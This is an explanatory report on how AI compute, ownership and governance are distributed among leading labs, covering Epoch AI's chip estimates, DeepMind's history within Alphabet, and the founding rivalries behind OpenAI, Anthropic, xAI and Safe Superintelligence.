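Many developers rent their computing power, so Epoch AI separately estimates the chips that companies own and the chips that labs use. For ownership, it starts with sales of chips by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, then uses company accounts, analysts' research and press reports to work out who bought them. To add up different kinds of chip, it converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can perform each second at its peak by the figure for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100s.

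The five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An edition of Epoch AI's newsletter gives a lower estimate of about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but both estimates show a modest increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, mostly in chips of its own design, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. The figure for China excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

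OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates for the five American labs with the most compute in December 2025. SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI, which Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX has acquired.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity |
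| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | An assumed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | An assumed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | The size of its known data centres |

The OpenAI figure is among the most reliable. OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI calculated how much computing that power could support, assuming OpenAI's mix of chips matched what Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's cloud spending gave a similar result, 1.64 million.

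The estimate for Google DeepMind depends much more on judgement. Epoch AI began with about 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumed that 69 per cent were already running. It then assigned 46 per cent of those to DeepMind, which gives about 1.6 million. Google has said that around half its AI compute goes to its cloud business, but it hasn't disclosed DeepMind's share, and Epoch AI admits that choosing it involved "significant guesswork". The Anthropic estimate has a different weakness because it relies on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors.

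The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Companies had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five labs used 38 per cent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the labs used 51 per cent. The 51 per cent figure is probably too high, because a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta. In its May analysis, Epoch AI concluded that the five labs probably had less than half of the world's AI compute.

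This weakens any claim that a few AGI developers control most of the world's computing power. Much of the rest runs the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements, smaller developers' models, and AI for fields such as biology and robotics. Some of it could still move to the frontier labs. Google and Meta can move chips from advertising to their own researchers, while OpenAI and Anthropic can rent more. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 per cent of the world's compute and grew fourfold each year while the total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that the labs could keep growing so fast without a much larger expansion of chip production.

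The shares also depend on the unit of measurement. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a newer Epoch AI index that measures how many AI agents a chip can serve at once. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips provided half the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but almost three-quarters of its capacity for running agents. Companies that bought many of those chips would therefore have larger shares on the newer index.

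Having many chips doesn't guarantee a leading model. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that technology executives widely believe those with the most computing power will build the most advanced systems. But Meta's lab had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as trying to catch up. Microsoft and Amazon own more chips than either lab used, but their own AI divisions appear much less advanced than Google's or Meta's.

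### The labs that were too small

Several of the labs founded in 2021 and 2022 couldn't afford to keep competing. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and paid to license its technology. Microsoft had already invested in Inflection. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept in June, hiring its chief executive, David Luan, and some of his colleagues. In August, Google did the same with Character.AI, a chatbot company whose founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google in 2021.

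All three start-ups continued to exist after these deals, which were not ordinary takeovers, but they lost the people most able to build new models. Adept said its original plan would have required raising much more money for its models. Like the newcomer in the invented example, it had large development costs and few customers to spread them across.

xAI is the clearest example of a later entrant that reached the frontier. It was building a data centre with 100,000 GPUs within about a year of its launch, but it spent some $6 billion on that project in 2024 and now belongs to a much larger company.

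Newer American labs have raised enough to train substantial models, but far less than the leading labs spend. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion that summer, and Reflection AI raised a similar amount in the autumn. By comparison, Anthropic spent about $2 billion on compute every six weeks in the first half of 2026.

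Reflection AI has also agreed to rent chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month. SpaceX is charging Google $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI converts to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price, Reflection AI would get about 46,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Investors are funding all three labs as independent attempts at advanced AI, but on these figures none yet has the resources of the leading five companies.

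### Rivals that own and supply one another

OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, and Microsoft is also one of its largest shareholders. OpenAI has reduced its dependence on Microsoft by signing contracts with Google and Amazon. Until April 2026, Microsoft gave OpenAI 20 per cent of its revenue from selling access to OpenAI's models, but OpenAI no longer receives a share.

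Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google for investment, computing power and sales. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in it and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services and about $114.5 billion on Google's over the next seven to ten years. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. If a customer chooses Anthropic's Claude over Google's Gemini, Google may still earn money from its shares in Anthropic and from renting chips to the company.

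Musk's SpaceX now supplies data centre capacity to two of its direct competitors in AI, Anthropic and Google. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google's contract with SpaceX started in October. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the two data centres by the middle of the year, and Epoch AI estimates that 1.1 million remained for SpaceX's own lab.

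Nvidia supplies all five labs, directly or through cloud companies, and invests in some of its customers. It already owned shares in Inflection and the Canadian lab Cohere in 2023, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Part of the money it invests in a lab can return to Nvidia when the lab buys or rents more of its chips. Google depends on Nvidia the least because it designs most of the chips it uses.

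These ties don't give the investors control over the labs' decisions. After Anthropic's listing, its seven founders will jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on key corporate matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board. Amazon and Google therefore can't simply order Anthropic to release or delay a model. OpenAI answers to its nonprofit parent, and the other three labs belong to Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. On this basis, there are still five independent decision-makers.

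The five labs' compute is as concentrated as if it were split equally among 4.5 labs, measured by the sum of their squared shares. Counting Anthropic as part of Google would reduce that number to 3.1. This overstates the concentration, because Google is an investor in Anthropic and not its owner, but the 4.5 figure leaves out Google's influence as an investor altogether.

The cloud suppliers Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle don't run any of the five leading labs, but their decisions about where to build data centres and whom to supply affect how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic can grow. The labs also have influence over the cloud companies, which are spending so much that they need the labs to keep paying. Nvidia and TSMC are harder to replace than the cloud companies. A long interruption at TSMC's factories in Taiwan would hold back all five labs, including Google DeepMind.

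## What was DeepMind's position inside Alphabet?

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, reportedly on the conditions that an ethics board would oversee its technology and that no army or spy agency would use it. They then tried for years to win legal independence but failed. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its own AI researchers and made the combined lab responsible for Gemini, its main AI model. By then Google had funded almost a decade of research that few start-ups could have afforded.

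### The sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London with the aim of building AGI. Companies House, the official British company register, lists its incorporation date as 23 September 2010 (*Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*). Interviewing Hassabis in June 2026, Jonathan Levin described the original plan as solving intelligence and then solving everything else (Stanford GSB, 2026). The founders tested their early ideas on games and had no product to sell.

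Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography of Hassabis came out in 2026, argues that Hassabis understood when he sold DeepMind that it needed somebody else's money. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Google gave DeepMind the backing of a parent company with ample cash, which OpenAI and Anthropic still lack.

DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) show that legal control of the company changed hands on 24 January 2014. The three founders resigned as directors that day, along with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had invested in the company, and three new directors took office. Google confirmed the purchase two days later, and press reports put the price at between $400 million and $650 million, according to the encyclopaedia article *Google DeepMind*. Hassabis kept running the lab, but a company's directors have final legal authority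 over it, and its shareholders can replace them.

### The ethics board

Hassabis confirmed both conditions in interviews about a year later. Neither company has published the agreement, so the details come from journalists. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* that the two sides had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. By his account, it gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

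Google gave up little at the time by agreeing to this, even though AGI was the reason DeepMind existed. By Hodson's description, the board would gain control only once DeepMind had built AGI, and somebody would first have to decide that it had. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had the same difficulty. A board with power over AGI alone would also have had no say over the many less capable systems that came before it.

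Only one meeting of the board is publicly known. Elon Musk, another early investor in DeepMind, hosted it at SpaceX in 2015, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of him. Hassabis attended, as did Google's Larry Page and Eric Schmidt. Musk came away thinking the board was worthless, and he helped found OpenAI later that year. DeepMind never disclosed the board's members, so outsiders can't rule out further meetings, but no public account describes any decision the board made.

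### The attempt to leave

DeepMind's leaders then looked for a legal structure that would protect the lab from its owner. Parmy Olson reported on the negotiations in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes her report. Her sources said the founders had considered a structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as what they were building.

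Olson reported that one option for DeepMind was to become a company limited by guarantee, a British form of company, common among charities, that has no shareholders. Its members promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails, and they usually choose the directors. Alphabet would have kept funding DeepMind and received an exclusive licence to its technology, on condition that Alphabet didn't use it for purposes such as weapons or surveillance.

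The plan would have changed who could dismiss the board. As a shareholder, Alphabet can replace DeepMind's directors at any time. Under the new structure, it would have had to rely on its contract with the lab and its ability to stop paying. The threat to withhold money would still have been powerful. In 2017, during the talks, DeepMind received £54 million in fees from other Alphabet companies and had expenses of £334 million, according to DeepMind's *Report and Financial Statements* (2018). An independent DeepMind would have needed about £280 million a year in additional funding to maintain that spending, and another £54 million if Alphabet had stopped buying its services.

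*Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, describes Suleyman as the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to make Google accept an ethics and safety board. In December 2019, he announced that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy job at Google. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) reports Mallaby's claim that Hassabis secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind. A successful fund could have given the lab its own income, but DeepMind's accounts for the following years show that it remained dependent on Alphabet.

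In April 2021, Hassabis told staff that the negotiations were over. He said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The founders had wanted people outside the company to be able to restrain Google, but the new arrangement left that job to Google's own managers.

### What the accounts show

DeepMind's British accounts are the best first-hand evidence of its dependence on Alphabet. The figures below are for DeepMind Technologies Limited, the company Google bought.

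| Year | Fees from other Alphabet companies | Financial result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | Expenses of £334 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | Profit of £44 million, its first |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | Profit of £113 million |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | Profit of £174 million |

DeepMind's profits came from sales within Alphabet, so they don't mean that it had become self-supporting. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reports that DeepMind sold only to Google companies. It had reportedly lost $649 million in 2019, the year before its first profit. For 2021, its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* list £1,365 million in fees, all from the group and 25 times the 2017 figure.

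According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the company adds a margin when it calculates what to charge for its research. Its profit therefore depends largely on an agreement between Alphabet companies, and a higher margin would increase that profit without any change in the research. The directors judged that the company could keep operating partly because Google LLC, which sits between it and Alphabet, had promised financial support for at least another twelve months.

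DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British company that sells research to Alphabet, also has very little of its own. Other Alphabet companies employ its entire workforce and charged it about £1 billion for their work in 2024. Its physical assets, all furniture and fittings, were worth £176,000. It had two directors, and one of them, Kenneth Yi, had joined the board on the day the founders resigned. Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind, a business unit inside Google, but he wasn't a director of the British company in 2023 or 2024.

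These documents show that DeepMind had no money, staff or board of its own with which to resist if Google decided to intervene. They can't show how much freedom Google gave the researchers from day to day, because an owner can control all of a lab's funding and still leave its scientists alone.

### The merger with Google Brain

Google intervened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* reported an interview from around that time in which Hassabis was still warning against moving too fast. Mallaby thinks the incentives for a gradual approach collapsed once consumers took to ChatGPT. Five months later, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime, OpenAI and Microsoft have literally parked the tanks on the lawn."

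In April 2023, Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) presented the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab and reported to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet. Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became its chief scientist. Alphabet also stopped counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the part of its accounts for experimental ventures such as self-driving cars.

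The stated mission changed too. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2020 gives the aim as to "solve intelligence to advance science and humanity". By DeepMind's *Directors' Report* (2024), which covers the year of the merger, the aim was to build AI responsibly, benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives. The new wording isn't strong evidence that DeepMind's priorities changed, since it adds responsibility and Google DeepMind's leaders still say they are working towards AGI. But the reference to "billions of people" could reflect Google's commercial interests, because it also describes Google's customers.

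Hassabis moved DeepMind's researchers onto shared code and gave teams defined goals, a method he had brought from his years in video games, according to TBPN Digest. The main result was Gemini, a family of models that Google sells to businesses and uses in its own products. DeepMind later took charge of the Gemini app too. Research delays could now hold up products, and poor sales could affect research priorities.

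DeepMind had built its reputation on open scientific papers. In April 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that the lab had tightened its internal vetting and was holding back some "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Many companies protect commercial research this way, but it means that outsiders trying to assess the possible dangers of the lab's work learn about some methods later, or not at all.

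### The pledge on weapons

The condition that Hassabis described in 2015 barred any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. Google made a separate promise in its AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It said it wouldn't design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. This promise applied to all of Google but allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training.

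Google removed the list of forbidden uses in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, another Google executive, explained the decision in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to protect people and support national security. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but doesn't rule out weapons.

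About 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking the lab's leaders to end Google's military contracts, but they didn't succeed. In December 2025, the US Defense Department launched GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff, with Gemini as its first model.

This is hard to reconcile with the condition that Hassabis described. The merger had made the older promise difficult to apply, because people from both DeepMind and Google Brain worked on Gemini. Google could have kept DeepMind's technology from the armed forces only by withholding Gemini from them. Since the 2014 agreement is secret, outsiders can't tell whether Google broke it, renegotiated it or had never been bound as firmly as Hassabis suggested.

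### Control moves to California

In August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that Hassabis would give up day-to-day control of DeepMind. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. He told staff in a memo that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time to focus on the wider questions (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026).

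His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had been the lab's chief technology officer. The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum* lists his responsibilities as Gemini model development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools. The app has more than 950 million monthly users. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, as Hassabis did, but as a senior vice president rather than as chief executive.

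Hassabis may still have influence. Pichai said Hassabis would advise on models and research, and Kavukcuoglu had worked at DeepMind for 13 years. But a Google spokesperson said Hassabis would have few direct reports, according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*. He can advise against releasing a model, but the person who manages the teams now answers to Pichai.

Insider.gr's *Google*, a Greek article relaying a Financial Times report, says that Google is moving control of its AI work from London to Silicon Valley and shifting the emphasis from scientific research to products. Kavukcuoglu had already moved in 2025 from London to Google's headquarters, where he works alongside Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Brin and Larry Page together hold just over half of the votes in Alphabet, so the two of them have ultimate control over DeepMind.

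Google was under commercial pressure at the time. It had planned to release the most capable version of its latest Gemini model in June but still had not done so in August. Several senior researchers had left for rivals, and some sources inside Google told Axios that low morale had contributed to the delay. In his own memo, Kavukcuoglu told staff to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

### Did Google protect the lab?

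There is good evidence that Google shielded DeepMind from commercial pressure for most of its first nine years there. Google covered losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year while the lab taught computers to play Go and predict the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold, the protein system, won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of a Nobel prize in 2024. A start-up with impatient investors would probably have had to look for a product much sooner. OpenAI, which had no wealthy parent company, created a profit-making arm in 2019 and sought money from Microsoft.

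Google could be patient with DeepMind because its own business was safe. When ChatGPT seemed to threaten that business, Google itself became the source of pressure on the lab. Dean, who left Google in August 2026 to start a company called Discovery Loop, has described a similar constraint. He told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interests, and suggested that he had less freedom to do so at Google because it was a public company.

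Strong evidence also supports the view that Alphabet's ownership left DeepMind's promises without force. The ethics board is not known to have made any decisions, Google executives took over the reviews, and the military now uses Gemini. DeepMind's work with British hospitals followed a similar course. It built Streams, an app that warned doctors about patients with kidney problems, and promised that patients' data would never be connected to Google's accounts or services. It also appointed a panel of outsiders to scrutinise the work. In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended. DeepMind said the hospitals would still control the data, but the move would put the team holding patients' records inside Google, despite the promise of separation.

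In each of these cases, Google could change the arrangement without asking anyone who had a reason to refuse. A promise binds a company more tightly if an outsider such as a regulator, a court or a trustee with a vote can enforce it. DeepMind's founders seem to have understood this, which is why they wanted a new legal structure rather than another committee.

It is less clear whether that structure would have worked. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit board kept legal control after the company began taking investors' money. In November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but employees and Microsoft backed him and he returned within five days. Two months later, OpenAI removed a ban on military uses from its public policies. Ownership by Google made DeepMind's promises easier to abandon, but an independent DeepMind might have abandoned them too. It would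 have needed money and chips as OpenAI did, and would probably have found it just as hard to refuse the people who provided them.

More charitably, Hassabis may have changed his mind about military work as international tensions grew, since he publicly defended the change to the weapons policy. The public record doesn't show whether he was sincere or under pressure from his employer. An outside board would have had to give its own reasons for agreeing to the change.

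### Which government has a hold on it?

DeepMind Technologies Limited is registered in Britain, which makes it a British company despite its foreign ownership. It has to follow British law, including laws on data protection, employment, tax and bribery. In 2017, the Information Commissioner found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The ruling was against the trust, but it forced changes to the project.

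A British government that wanted to control the development of AGI would struggle to do so through DeepMind's British company, which has little of what is needed to develop it. The company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024, an average of about 0.8 megawatts. OpenAI had more than 2,000 times as much power capacity at the end of 2025. The British company's energy figures cover only operations it controls, so they can't include any large data centre used to train Gemini. DeepMind trains its models on Google's chips.

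If the British government ordered DeepMind to stop training a model, the researchers in London would have to obey, but Google could ask its staff in California to continue with the same code on the same chips. An American order to Alphabet would stop the work throughout the group, because Alphabet controls all of it. American law can also restrict the lab's equipment and models. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for exporting the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for close allies such as Britain. The Trump administration dropped it in May. A stricter rule could prevent researchers in London from holding a copy of a model they had helped to build.

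The British government has gained some power over DeepMind's ownership since Google bought the company. The National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, lets ministers block or impose conditions on purchases that threaten national security, and AI is one of the sectors in which buyers must notify the government. The Act covers only deals made after 11 November 2020, so ministers can't use it to review Google's purchase. They could examine a sale of DeepMind, and they might also be able to examine a transfer of important technology out of the British company, since the law covers assets as well as businesses.

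Britain's other source of influence is DeepMind's staff. Google can't easily replace hundreds of experienced researchers, and many of them may not want to move to California. That gives the government some bargaining power, which shrinks as Google moves decision-making and senior staff to the United States.

So far, Britain has mostly relied on cooperation with the lab. In December 2025, the government announced a partnership with Google DeepMind on science and clean energy (Kahn, 2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*). As part of it, the lab is to open its first automated research laboratory in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *UKtech50 2026 winner*. One of the magazine's judges praised Hassabis for keeping the lab's research firmly grounded in the UK. Eight months later, he handed control to a colleague in California, a decision that was Alphabet's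 to make.

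## Why did worry about one leading lab lead to more labs?

OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 largely because they didn't want Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, to build AGI first. People who had helped build OpenAI later lost confidence in it and founded Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. The founders of all four labs gave safety as a reason for starting them, but they also added competitors to the field they were worried about.

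A founder who distrusts the leading lab and expects AGI to arrive whatever she does has no influence over the outcome if she stays out. If she starts her own lab, she might build AGI first, and in the meantime researchers and governments will listen to her. But the leading lab then has a new rival, which may make it hurry.

An example with invented numbers shows how founding a second lab can lower or raise the overall risk. Suppose a founder thinks the leading lab would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster with AGI, her own lab would have a 10 per cent chance, and she has a one-in-four chance of building AGI first. Founding her lab cuts the overall risk from 30 to 25 per cent. If competition makes both labs hurry, adding six percentage points to each one's risk, the total rises to 31 per cent, slightly higher than if she had stayed out. If her lab is in fact no safer than the leader's,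 the total is 36 per cent.

Her calculation therefore depends heavily on her opinion of her own lab, about which she is least impartial. The leading lab's founders probably think of themselves as the 10 per cent lab too. When many people make this calculation, the most confident of them go ahead, whether or not they are right.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

The best evidence about OpenAI's founding is *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's replies to it. In May 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong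 to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires should decide how to use the technology when the right choice wasn't obvious.

Musk was particularly afraid of DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He doesn't explain in the emails why he thought DeepMind had this philosophy.

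OpenAI was competing with DeepMind before publishing anything. On the day of its launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits, and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay. The next day, OpenAI increased salaries by $100,000. OpenAI's research also helped DeepMind, the lab it was meant to counterbalance. In July 2017, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles.

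The founders had promised openness, but privately they saw limits to it. When a correspondent warned Musk in January 2016 that publishing AI research could make the world less safe, Sutskever replied that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

By mid-2017 the founders had decided that they needed far more computing power than a nonprofit could pay for. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, and estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. The founders began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of it, though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew.

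A week later, Sutskever and Greg Brockman sent Musk and Altman a letter. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they objected to "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They asked Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and whether AGI was his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their decisions. Musk ended the talks the same day.

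The founders told one another that they feared Google years before anybody sued, which is good evidence that they meant it. But the letter also shows that they struggled to separate that fear from their own ambitions. Musk didn't want any one person to control AGI, yet he asked for control himself. In early 2018 he argued that OpenAI had no hope against Google unless it attached itself to Tesla, his car company, and he left the board that February. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, both sides had agreed on a for-profit structure in 2017, and the talks failed because the others refused him full control.

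Musk says Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" to which he had given $38 million. He sued in February 2024, asking the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm and to remove both men from their posts (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* notes that the jury did not decide whether the two men had breached their duty to the original mission. Musk said he would appeal, CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports, but the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact.

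No court has ruled on what the founders promised one another, and the emails can't fully settle it. Many passages are blacked out, both sides had an interest in which messages became public, and some of the important conversations took place by phone.

### The labs that came out of OpenAI

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic. The New Yorker investigated the break in April 2026, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes its findings at length. Amodei concluded in his notes from the time that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". He also described a meeting at which Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting a coup and then denied having said it. Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior". The notes give only Amodei's side of the dispute, and he now runs OpenAI's closest competitor.

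Amodei's public explanation is less personal. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that he had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own with people you trust. The personal dispute and the safety concern may be impossible to separate. If Amodei believed that the head of a lab building AGI was dishonest, that was itself a reason to think the lab unsafe.

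By 2023 Musk distrusted OpenAI as well as Google. In March he registered xAI and signed an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At xAI's launch in July he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. Eight years earlier, Altman had given him much the same argument for founding OpenAI. Musk's plan for safety was to make the AI as curious as possible, on the theory that it would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

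There is more evidence of other motives in Musk's case than in Amodei's. He had sought control of OpenAI and tried to attach it to Tesla. In October 2022 he complained to Altman about its $20 billion valuation, saying that he had provided almost all of its early funding. Altman attributed Musk's lawsuit to business rivalry: "He's a competitor and we're doing well," he said in late 2024, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Altman had an obvious interest in that explanation, but Musk did not sue until he owned a competing lab.

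Sutskever took longest to leave OpenAI. He had warned about one-man control in 2017, and before the board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023, he compiled about 70 pages of messages as evidence against Altman and Brockman. He left in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their launch statement, they promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, and a business model that would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. A lab with nothing to sell puts little pressure on its rivals to release sooner, but it still competes with them for researchers, chips and investors.

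Money is a weak explanation for why programmers joined OpenAI in its first years, because they took large pay cuts to work there, according to the New Yorker. Money is harder to rule out as a motive in later years. Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars without a product, so by 2024 a well-known researcher no longer had to give up wealth to act on principle.

### The promise to stop competing

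OpenAI's founders understood that they might be contributing to a race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018. That April, OpenAI published its Charter, promising to stop competing with another project that came close to AGI first and to help it. Musk, who had just left the board, replied "Sounds fine" after seeing a draft.

OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to assist it instead. The promise never takes effect if OpenAI believes that it is ahead, and by September 2026 Brockman believed that OpenAI had already reached AGI. The requirement that the other project be "value-aligned" is probably a greater obstacle. OpenAI's founders started it because they distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI in turn. A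 lab is unlikely to certify a rival as value-aligned when one of them was founded out of distrust of the other.

OpenAI's need for money soon conflicted with the promise. In a draft announcement of its new for-profit company in March 2019, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors received nothing. It was also negotiating with Microsoft. According to the New Yorker, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the deal, the first of which was to preserve this clause, and Altman agreed. In June, Amodei discovered that the contract would let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, and now says he doesn't remember the exchange. Tech Brew's similar account relies on the New Yorker article.

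The veto over mergers gave an outside investor power over the form of help that OpenAI had just described, though it wouldn't have prevented OpenAI from halting its own work or lending staff to a rival. OpenAI's dependence grew in January 2023, when Microsoft announced a much larger investment. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI would effectively hand over control to Microsoft until it had repaid the money with a profit. On those terms, Microsoft would have had a great deal to lose if OpenAI stopped competing.

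OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published a month later, still listed the clause among the company's protections against a race. As far as is known, OpenAI came closest to combining with a rival in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and then approached Amodei about a merger with Anthropic (Palazzolo, *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*). The board was trying to persuade Amodei to replace Altman as chief executive, which was not the Charter's purpose, and the idea "didn't get very far" (Palazzolo, *Anthropic Goes It Alone*).

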